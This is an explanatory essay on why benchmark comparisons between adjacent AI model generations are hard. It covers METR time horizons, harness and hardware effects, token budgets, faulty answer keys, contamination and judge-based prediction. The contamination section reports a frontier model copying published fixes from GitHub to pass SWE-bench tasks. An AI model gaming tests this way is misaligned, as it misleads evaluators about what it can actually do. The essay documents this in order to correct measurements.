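METR introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). No single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single-step jobs that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, consists of research problems on which most experts make only some progress in eight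 hours.

METR times skilled people on the tasks, runs each model on them and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotting h against release date on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

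For Claude Mythos Preview, h was about 16 hours, and Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours. Those two figures imply that b is about 1, so each doubling of task length halves the model's odds of success. With b fixed at 1, the curve predicts these success rates for that model and for a successor with twice the horizon:

| Human time for the task | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 32 hours | Difference |
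|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.8 points |
| 1 hour | 94.1% | 97.0% | 2.9 points |
| 4 hours | 80.0% | 88.9% | 8.9 points |
| 16 hours | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |

The longest tasks best distinguish the two models, but METR's suite had very few of them. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, said that by April the best models could reliably do all but a dozen or so. If a new model can improve on only twelve tasks, it must solve at least six of them, and fail none that the earlier model solved, for a single run to show a significant difference.

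METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and they widen near the edge of the suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with an upper bound of about 60 hours. The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. According to METR, the curve's shape depends heavily on how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures there flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

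In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low threshold and that the same tasks would leave plenty of headroom if models had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He has a point about reliability, since few people would delegate work to a system that fails half the time. But the stricter threshold gives testers no new information for comparing two models, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, fitted to the same successes and failures. The 80% horizon is also at least as sensitive to the curve's shape as the 50% horizon.

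Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within that range, a small gain in capability could produce a large increase in a model's horizon. Outside it, the usual assumption held up fairly well, which supports the estimates for models with horizons of several hours, but the data can't show whether it holds for tasks that take weeks.

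The human times also contain errors. METR uses the average time of successful attempts and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts and from tasks that no person completed, whose times METR had to estimate. This widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

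Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of its peers and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that it can score every task automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. If a new model is better at handling vague instructions or recovering from a serious error, these tasks may miss most of the improvement.

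The record also has gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all. Omitting one model has little effect on a long trend, but it rules out comparing that model with its immediate predecessor or successor.

### The cost of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but someone has to write them and find people to do them. In April 2026, the METR researcher who counted the remaining tasks estimated that adding fifty tasks of 32 hours each would cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing them. Two human attempts at each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. That implies more than $300 an hour, which is high for wages alone, though failed attempts and recruitment would add to the cost. GPQA's cost of about a hundred thousand dollars, perhaps a tenth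 as much, shocked many academics in 2024.

The new tasks might not stay useful for long. If horizons double every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be followed by one at 32 hours after four months and another at 64 hours after eight. Writing and timing the tasks could take much of that period.

However, a tester does not need human times to decide whether one model beats another. Both models can attempt the same 32-hour tasks, and the tester can compare their successes without knowing whether a person would need 25 hours or 50. Human attempts help to show that a task is possible and fair, and they place the result on a scale that goes back to GPT-2. A tester interested only in adjacent generations could spend much of the million dollars on more tasks and runs instead. Detecting a difference between 50% and 66.7% still requires about 130 tasks per model, by the formula for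 separate samples and single runs, though pairing and repeated runs would reduce that number.

METR has since extended its suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Estimating a task's length is much cheaper than paying people to do the task, but ErnestScribbler's results suggest that a consistent error in the estimates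 could shift horizons a great deal.

Some of the new tasks have a floor effect. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

METR has also piloted a comparison that needs only one task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The task has no pass mark to limit the score. But several releases separate the two models, so the pilot can't show whether the method would detect a smaller improvement. With only one task, it also can't show whether Fable 5 would give the same advantage on other research.

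### A clear line through uncertain points

Uncertain measurements of individual models can still produce a precise trend. If a developer releases a model every three months while horizons double every four, each model's horizon is about 1.7 times its predecessor's, an increase of 0.75 of a doubling. If the 95% interval for each model extends by a factor of two either way, its standard error is about half a doubling. With independent errors, the standard error of the difference between successive models is 0.72 of a doubling, almost as large as the improvement. A test at the 5% level would detect the improvement only about 18% of the time.

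Three years of these releases give thirteen models and nine doublings of the time horizon. A line fitted to all thirteen would give a doubling time of about 3.6 to 4.4 months, with 95% confidence. The errors move individual points above or below the line, but they don't accumulate as the horizons grow.

Real errors are correlated across models, because the models attempt mostly the same tasks. If METR overestimated how long humans take on every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time and the ratio between neighbouring models' horizons would stay the same. This probably explains much of the stability that ErnestScribbler found. It also means a paired analysis of two neighbouring models could distinguish them better than a comparison of their published intervals. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026 and reported a long-run doubling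 time of 196 days for both versions (METR, 2026), though the new series takes its earliest models from the old one.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line and adding more models won't correct it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, the estimated horizons of recent models are too low, and progress on the suite has been faster than the chart shows.

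A precise trend on benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, agents handle tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments to the OpenAI data. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still shows substantial progress, with success on two-to-four-hour research tasks rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. These records can also understate the gap between models, because researchers may give better models harder work, and the success rate then rises less than the models' capability. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the hours on METR's chart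 describe work inside a laboratory, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models improved.

Changes in the pace of progress are harder to establish than the trend itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main estimate that capabilities have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. He concedes that the public models alone also fit an account in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the underlying rate never changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test them.

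## Experiments that change the test and keep the model

A tester can measure how much a score depends on the test by keeping the same model, changing one condition, such as the harness or the machine's memory, and seeing how far the score moves. A comparison of two models can't show how much of the difference between their scores comes from the test. If changing one condition moves a model's score by ten points, a ten-point lead over a model tested under other conditions is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

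Adjacent generations usually differ by less than that on coding benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that papers present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in about six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Chance alone can produce differences of that size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points with the same model and harness.

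A change in test conditions that raises every model's score by the same amount distorts comparisons only between scores from different conditions. But if the change helps one model more than another, the gap between them depends on the conditions, even when both models are tested under the same ones. Suppose a bigger machine adds two points to an old model's score and six to its successor's. A tester who runs both models on small machines will find a gap four points smaller than a tester who runs both on big ones.

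### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two best scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

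The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra has to choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows long, it also replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step that OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each:

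| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between developers because every model gets the same minimal interface. Astra scored far higher with the adapter, but this left almost no room to measure a better model, since a successor could improve on 99.9% by only a tenth of a point. The six adapter scores lie within 3.2 points of each other, while the Standard scores span 45 points.

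In the Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 separated recent models much more widely than older benchmarks did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both close to the test's floor. Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points above Sol, although the two models are four points apart on the ECI.

Some of Sol's difficulty came from the harness. OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. With reasoning kept and compaction turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Its score was still far below Astra's adapter scores. Those scores come from a semi-private set of games, so the comparison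 is imperfect, but Sol did better on the public games than on the official test, so the difference in games probably doesn't explain Astra's lead.

A false comparison spread between Astra's score of 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had compared them without disclosing the difference. Changing Astra's harness accounted for 37 of the 92 points between the scores.

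A harness can also close a large gap between models. Claude Opus 5's official score is 30.16%, but Strands Agents claims 99.95% for the same model in the open-source harness it makes. If that unverified claim is right, Opus 5 and Astra tie at nearly 100% in their best harnesses, although they are more than 30 points apart in the Standard harness.

### Harnesses in coding tests

Changing the harness often changes coding benchmark scores more than a new model generation does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's, an open model, by up to 15.

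*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked for the same effect in the public SWE-bench leaderboard. For models listed with at least two harnesses, the median range between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. For harnesses, the median range across models was 12.0 points. These comparisons weren't controlled experiments, though. Even repeat submissions that named the same harness and model differed by a median of 5.4 points, and the largest differences suggest that teams had changed the harness between submissions.

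After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds a gap of 45.1 points between the best and worst models and only 8.7 between the best and worst harnesses. The choice of model therefore matters more than the choice of harness when the candidates run from weak to strong. But adjacent generations may differ by only a few points, and an 8.7-point harness effect is large compared with a gap that small.

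Stronger models may depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for later Opus models. The Opus range covers fewer harnesses and mixes Opus 4 with Opus 4.5, so the comparison is inconclusive. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, better models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but this pattern disappeared when only full marks counted as a pass (+0.16).

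A harness can hide a better model's advantage by doing the hard parts itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied how the work was split between harness and model in a data-handling job with deliberate faults. When the harness performed every critical step and the model only filled in templates, average scores were highest and the models tied. When the model had to do everything, differences appeared, but the weakest models sometimes failed at the clerical work of writing out the final records, which made it unclear whether they had made the right decisions. A company whose harness already compensates for its old model's mistakes may therefore see little benefit from a new model that no longer makes them.

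### Machines and model access

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, varying only the computing resources across six settings. The strictest setting killed a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor allocation, and the loosest had no cap. The uncapped runs scored 6 points higher than the strictest ones (p < 0.01).

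Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. The model was now succeeding with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

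A tight memory limit can distort a comparison even when both models use identical machines. One Terminal-Bench task requires fitting a statistical network. Some models first install the usual Python data science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others avoid this by writing the mathematics from scratch. If a new model tends to install the big packages and its predecessor doesn't, a small machine will lower the new model's score for a habit that would do no harm on a larger one.

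Scores on software tasks that need less memory are less sensitive to the memory available. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such tests until the testers have documented and matched their setups. This is sensible, but many gaps between adjacent model generations are no larger than that.

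Test results also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or ignored the requested reasoning effort. Hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. They usually fix such faults over time, but independent testers want results soon after a release, when the faults are most likely to affect the newer model.

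Even one organisation's scores may not be comparable over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026. Unless Epoch AI reran the older models, part of any later gain may come from the upgrade.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) studied that limit with three generations of models from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave every model the same harness, prompts and budget, and ran it five times on each task under each of two feedback conditions. They then measured how much the score on each benchmark rose when models could use more tokens than the benchmark usually allows.

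| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains are several times the usual gap between generations, although the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. The gains on the coding tests are small partly because the usual token budgets for those tests are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on them when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

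Newer models often make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. A small budget can therefore hide much of the difference between generations, even when every model gets the same budget.

AISI found the same pattern in cybersecurity tasks. For the best current models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If, for example, horizons doubled every 4.8 months at the small budget and every 3 months at the large one, a model released three months after its predecessor would have a horizon 1.5 times as long at the small budget and twice as long at the large one.

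A likely reason is that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which best separate the newest models. In a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's earlier experiment, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the larger limit, a run cost around $10 on average, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

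More tokens won't reveal a gap on every task. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The number of answers a model may submit has a similarly large effect. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 times and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. This raised scores over counting only the first submission by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 14.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. Few users can give that feedback immediately, so the higher figures show what a model can achieve with a reliable checker.

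### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's items mark correct answers as wrong, and a new model halves its predecessor's error rate on the valid items, from 4% to 2%. The score rises from 0.97 × 96% = 93.1% to 0.97 × 98% = 95.1%. The gap is almost as wide as it would be on a test without faulty items, but it looks less impressive because recorded failures fall by only 28%, from 6.9% to 4.9%, even though real failures have halved. The next model can gain at most 1.9 points, although a score of 95.1% appears to leave room for 4.9.

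If 30% of the items were faulty in the same way, the scores would be 67.2% and 68.6%. The gap would shrink to 1.4 points, and progress on the benchmark would seem to have stalled when the models had nearly reached the highest achievable score.

Auditors have found error rates of about that size. OpenAI examined the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details of the original fix that the task never mentioned, such as a function called get_annotation. Others checked for features missing from the description. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a good model often failed. The faulty problems it found, about 82, make up 16% of the full 500.

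OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, in a separate review, counted 249 (34.1%). Models must pass some of the broken tasks, because the best score had already reached 80.3%, and no model could score much above 73% if every broken task rejected correct answers. Some broken tasks have tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes.

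Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks, and a second engineer tested each corrected instruction by solving the task without having seen the original. The total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's estimate, partly because it includes 223 tasks where only the grading files changed.

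The repaired benchmark was nearly saturated. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5%, a difference of about nine tasks. On a harder set of 51 tasks, Astra solved 46 and Sol 42, but this difference is not statistically significant even if Astra solved every task that Sol did. One part of the audit also used failed runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was more likely to find faults in tasks those models had failed than in tasks that only other models had failed, which may slightly favour Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

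FrontierMath had a similar proportion of errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, the share of problems with errors was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. This is consistent with the errors having lowered every model's score, which can narrow the gaps between models without changing their order.

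Other test faults hide a gap between models by letting inadequate solutions pass. In one SWE-bench Pro task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the tests covered only the error paths of a new storage feature, so code that did nothing could pass. An old model that submitted such code would have received the same score as a new model that built the complete feature.

A faulty test can even give the better model a lower score. In another task, two of the AI agents followed the instructions and reported a name as "Sample.app", but the test's expected answer was "Sample". A new model that follows instructions more exactly than its predecessor would lose points on that task.

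### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can make equally capable models score differently. A newer model has usually trained on more recent text, which is more likely to include a benchmark's answers and public discussion of them. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced that parameter.

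Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about that much in six months. These tasks could have added at most 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's lead over an earlier model, and they added less if the earlier model also solved some of them.

To see how widespread contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. The experiment shows that the models had seen test material, but it did not measure how much this raised their scores.

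A model can also find the answer during the test. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, so the fix is often online or in the project's recorded history. Dan and colleagues found 351 solved tasks on which a frontier model had copied the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of them. The 114 it no longer solved account for almost 16 points on the original benchmark.

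Such leaks can hide a gap between models as well as create one. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, tested its own model, Composer 2.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer's from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened the gap from 12.4 points to 19.0. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but the restrictions lowered its own model's score more.

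Blocking the internet can't remove what a model learned in training. Private questions help if they stay private, but a model's developer may still have access to them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

When models share a harness, it is easier to attribute a difference in their scores to the models themselves. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general system should be able to manage its own notes through a minimal interface. Epoch AI favors standard harnesses because a developer who adjusts the software for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. A team that spends a month on the new model's harness and a day on the old model's will probably find an improvement even if the new model is no better.

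The argument for giving each model its best harness is that people use models that way. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning. A harness that discards it gives every model the same interface but puts models trained to use it at a disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in recommending that models be tested with its production settings, but its experiment with Sol shows that this disadvantage is real. Epoch AI accepts the argument when the aim is to find out what the best systems can do, and for that it recommends leading products such as Claude Code.

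Testing the same models with several harnesses would show whether the result depends on the choice of harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but even agreement of 0.577 would leave plenty of room for the models' order to change between harnesses.

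Comparing adjacent generations from one developer avoids much of the dispute about fairness, because both models can usually use the same production software and the tester doesn't have to choose between a neutral interface and a realistic one. That software may still suit one generation better, so it is safer to run both models in the harness tuned for the old one and again in the harness tuned for the new one, with the same machines, token budget and number of attempts. If the new model leads in both harnesses, the choice of harness is unlikely to explain its lead. If it leads only in its own, the improvement depends on using the new model with the new harness, and a customer who keeps the old harness may see no improvement.

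## Finding differences in tests that both models pass

When two models solve the same items, a tester can look for signs of greater ability in their transcripts or search for other items that only one of them can solve. Both approaches have worked on models that differ widely in ability, but there is less evidence that they can separate adjacent generations.

### Predicting ability from correct answers

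In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions simulated saturation with models whose abilities they could already measure. They grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. The main results cover 16 open models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026.

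An item counted as saturated if the three best earlier models had all solved it. The researchers sampled up to 100 saturated items in each of four fields and collected the new models' transcripts. They discarded transcripts with wrong answers, so predictions could be based only on how a model had solved an item. To measure each new model's true ability, they fitted an item response model to its results on the harder items, which at least one of those three earlier models had failed.

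They compared four ways of turning transcripts into predictions. The simplest measures features of the text, such as its length, the number of tool calls and how often the model hedges or corrects itself. Another uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. In absolute scoring, a language model reads one transcript at a time and rates the capability behind it from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the language model reads two correct transcripts for the same item and must pick the one by the more capable model. It sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, in case it favours one position.

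To convert these choices into abilities, the researchers calibrated the judge on pairs of earlier models. They assumed that the log-odds of the judge preferring a model rise in proportion to that model's lead in ability. Suppose the judge prefers the better model in three out of four comparisons when its lead is one unit. If the judge also prefers a new model three times out of four over an old one with an ability of 0.5, the new model's estimated ability is 1.5. The final prediction averages such estimates over the earlier models and the benchmarks.

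The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group. The table shows each method's mean squared error:

| Field | Baseline | Text features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
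| All four | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

The researchers used a significance test that penalises confident mistakes as well as large ones. The overall gain from pairwise judging was significant on this test (p = .005), but the only individual fields with a significant gain were coding and cybersecurity. Models take many steps to complete those tasks and can approach them very differently, while two correct answers to a science question may look much alike.

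### How much the judge adds

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. The study's overall ability estimates for coding average −0.91 for the models of early 2025, 0.31 for those of late 2025 and 1.33 for those of early 2026. Extending the first rise by another half-year would have predicted 1.52 for every early-2026 model, with a mean squared error of about 0.14. For the same models, the baseline's error was 1.64 and pairwise judging's was 0.11. This suggests that a trend line would have done nearly as well as the judge, though the comparison is rough because the study calculates the baseline and judging errors from abilities on the harder items alone.

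The late-2025 results are better evidence for the judge. Those models were much more spread out in coding, from −0.90 to 1.12. A forecaster who assigned every model the group's exact average would have had an error of about 0.62. Pairwise judging had an error of 0.17, so the judge was evidently telling stronger models in the group from weaker ones.

Gaps between adjacent generations can be much smaller than that. Kimi K2.5 and its successor Kimi K2.6 have estimated coding abilities of 1.25 and 1.46. An error of 0.14 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.37 units, nearly twice the gap between the two models. The gap is also uncertain, because each estimate has a 95% interval of about ±0.27. Showing the judge both models' transcripts side by side might work better, since a bias that affected both equally would cancel out. The study compared new models only with earlier ones, so it didn't test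 this.

Its definition of saturation also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" items. When the researchers kept only items that every earlier and new model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. It was still 19% in coding, but 118% in science, which is worse than guessing the old average.

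Pairwise judging cost $55–105 for each half-year's models, and about $6 was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity. But in mathematics, the predictions for early 2026 got worse as the judge read more items, which suggests a consistent bias rather than chance.

### What the judge responds to

In one comparison from the study, a judge correctly preferred the stronger model, but for a poor reason. Both gpt-oss-20b and the much stronger GLM-5.2 correctly found the two energy levels of a simple quantum system. gpt-oss-20b recalled the result as a standard fact, while GLM-5.2 derived it in about three times as much text. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 because of the derivation, whichever answer came first. It missed a slip in the derivation, where GLM-5.2 wrote that two squares add up to 1 when they add up to 2. In absolute scoring, both transcripts got 6 out of 10. A new model that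 found the answer immediately and stated it briefly might have lost that comparison.

Length alone doesn't explain the judge's success, though. The text features included length, and they predicted ability much less accurately.

To find out which parts of a transcript matter, the researchers removed one kind of material at a time. Removing the model's reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The rise in mathematics, from 0.31 to 0.51, was not significant. Removing tool calls and their output raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding, even though tool use fills about half of the transcripts in both fields. The messages that models write between these steps carried no detectable information.

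The importance of reasoning is a problem for anyone testing frontier models, because developers of closed models usually hide their models' reasoning. The researchers therefore tried pairwise judging on coding transcripts with the reasoning removed, for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. But to beat it, the judge only had to recognise that these models were better than the average open model of the previous half-year. Beating the baseline on both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are adjacent generations, doesn't establish that the judge could tell them apart.

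### The first reasoning models

Pairwise judging failed badly on mathematics for the models of early 2025. Five of the eight new models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, reasoned at length before answering, while the other three answered in the older style, without doing so. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, and the researchers had calibrated it only on other models from the second half of 2024. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three older-style models but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the judge underestimated their ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If such a prediction gave a model an even chance of solving an item of ordinary discrimination, the model's real chance would be 89–95%.

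The judge did worse than assuming no progress. The baseline's error over all eight models was 3.41, so its error for the five reasoning models can't have exceeded 5.5. The judge must therefore have placed at least one of those five, and probably most, below the average model of the previous half-year.

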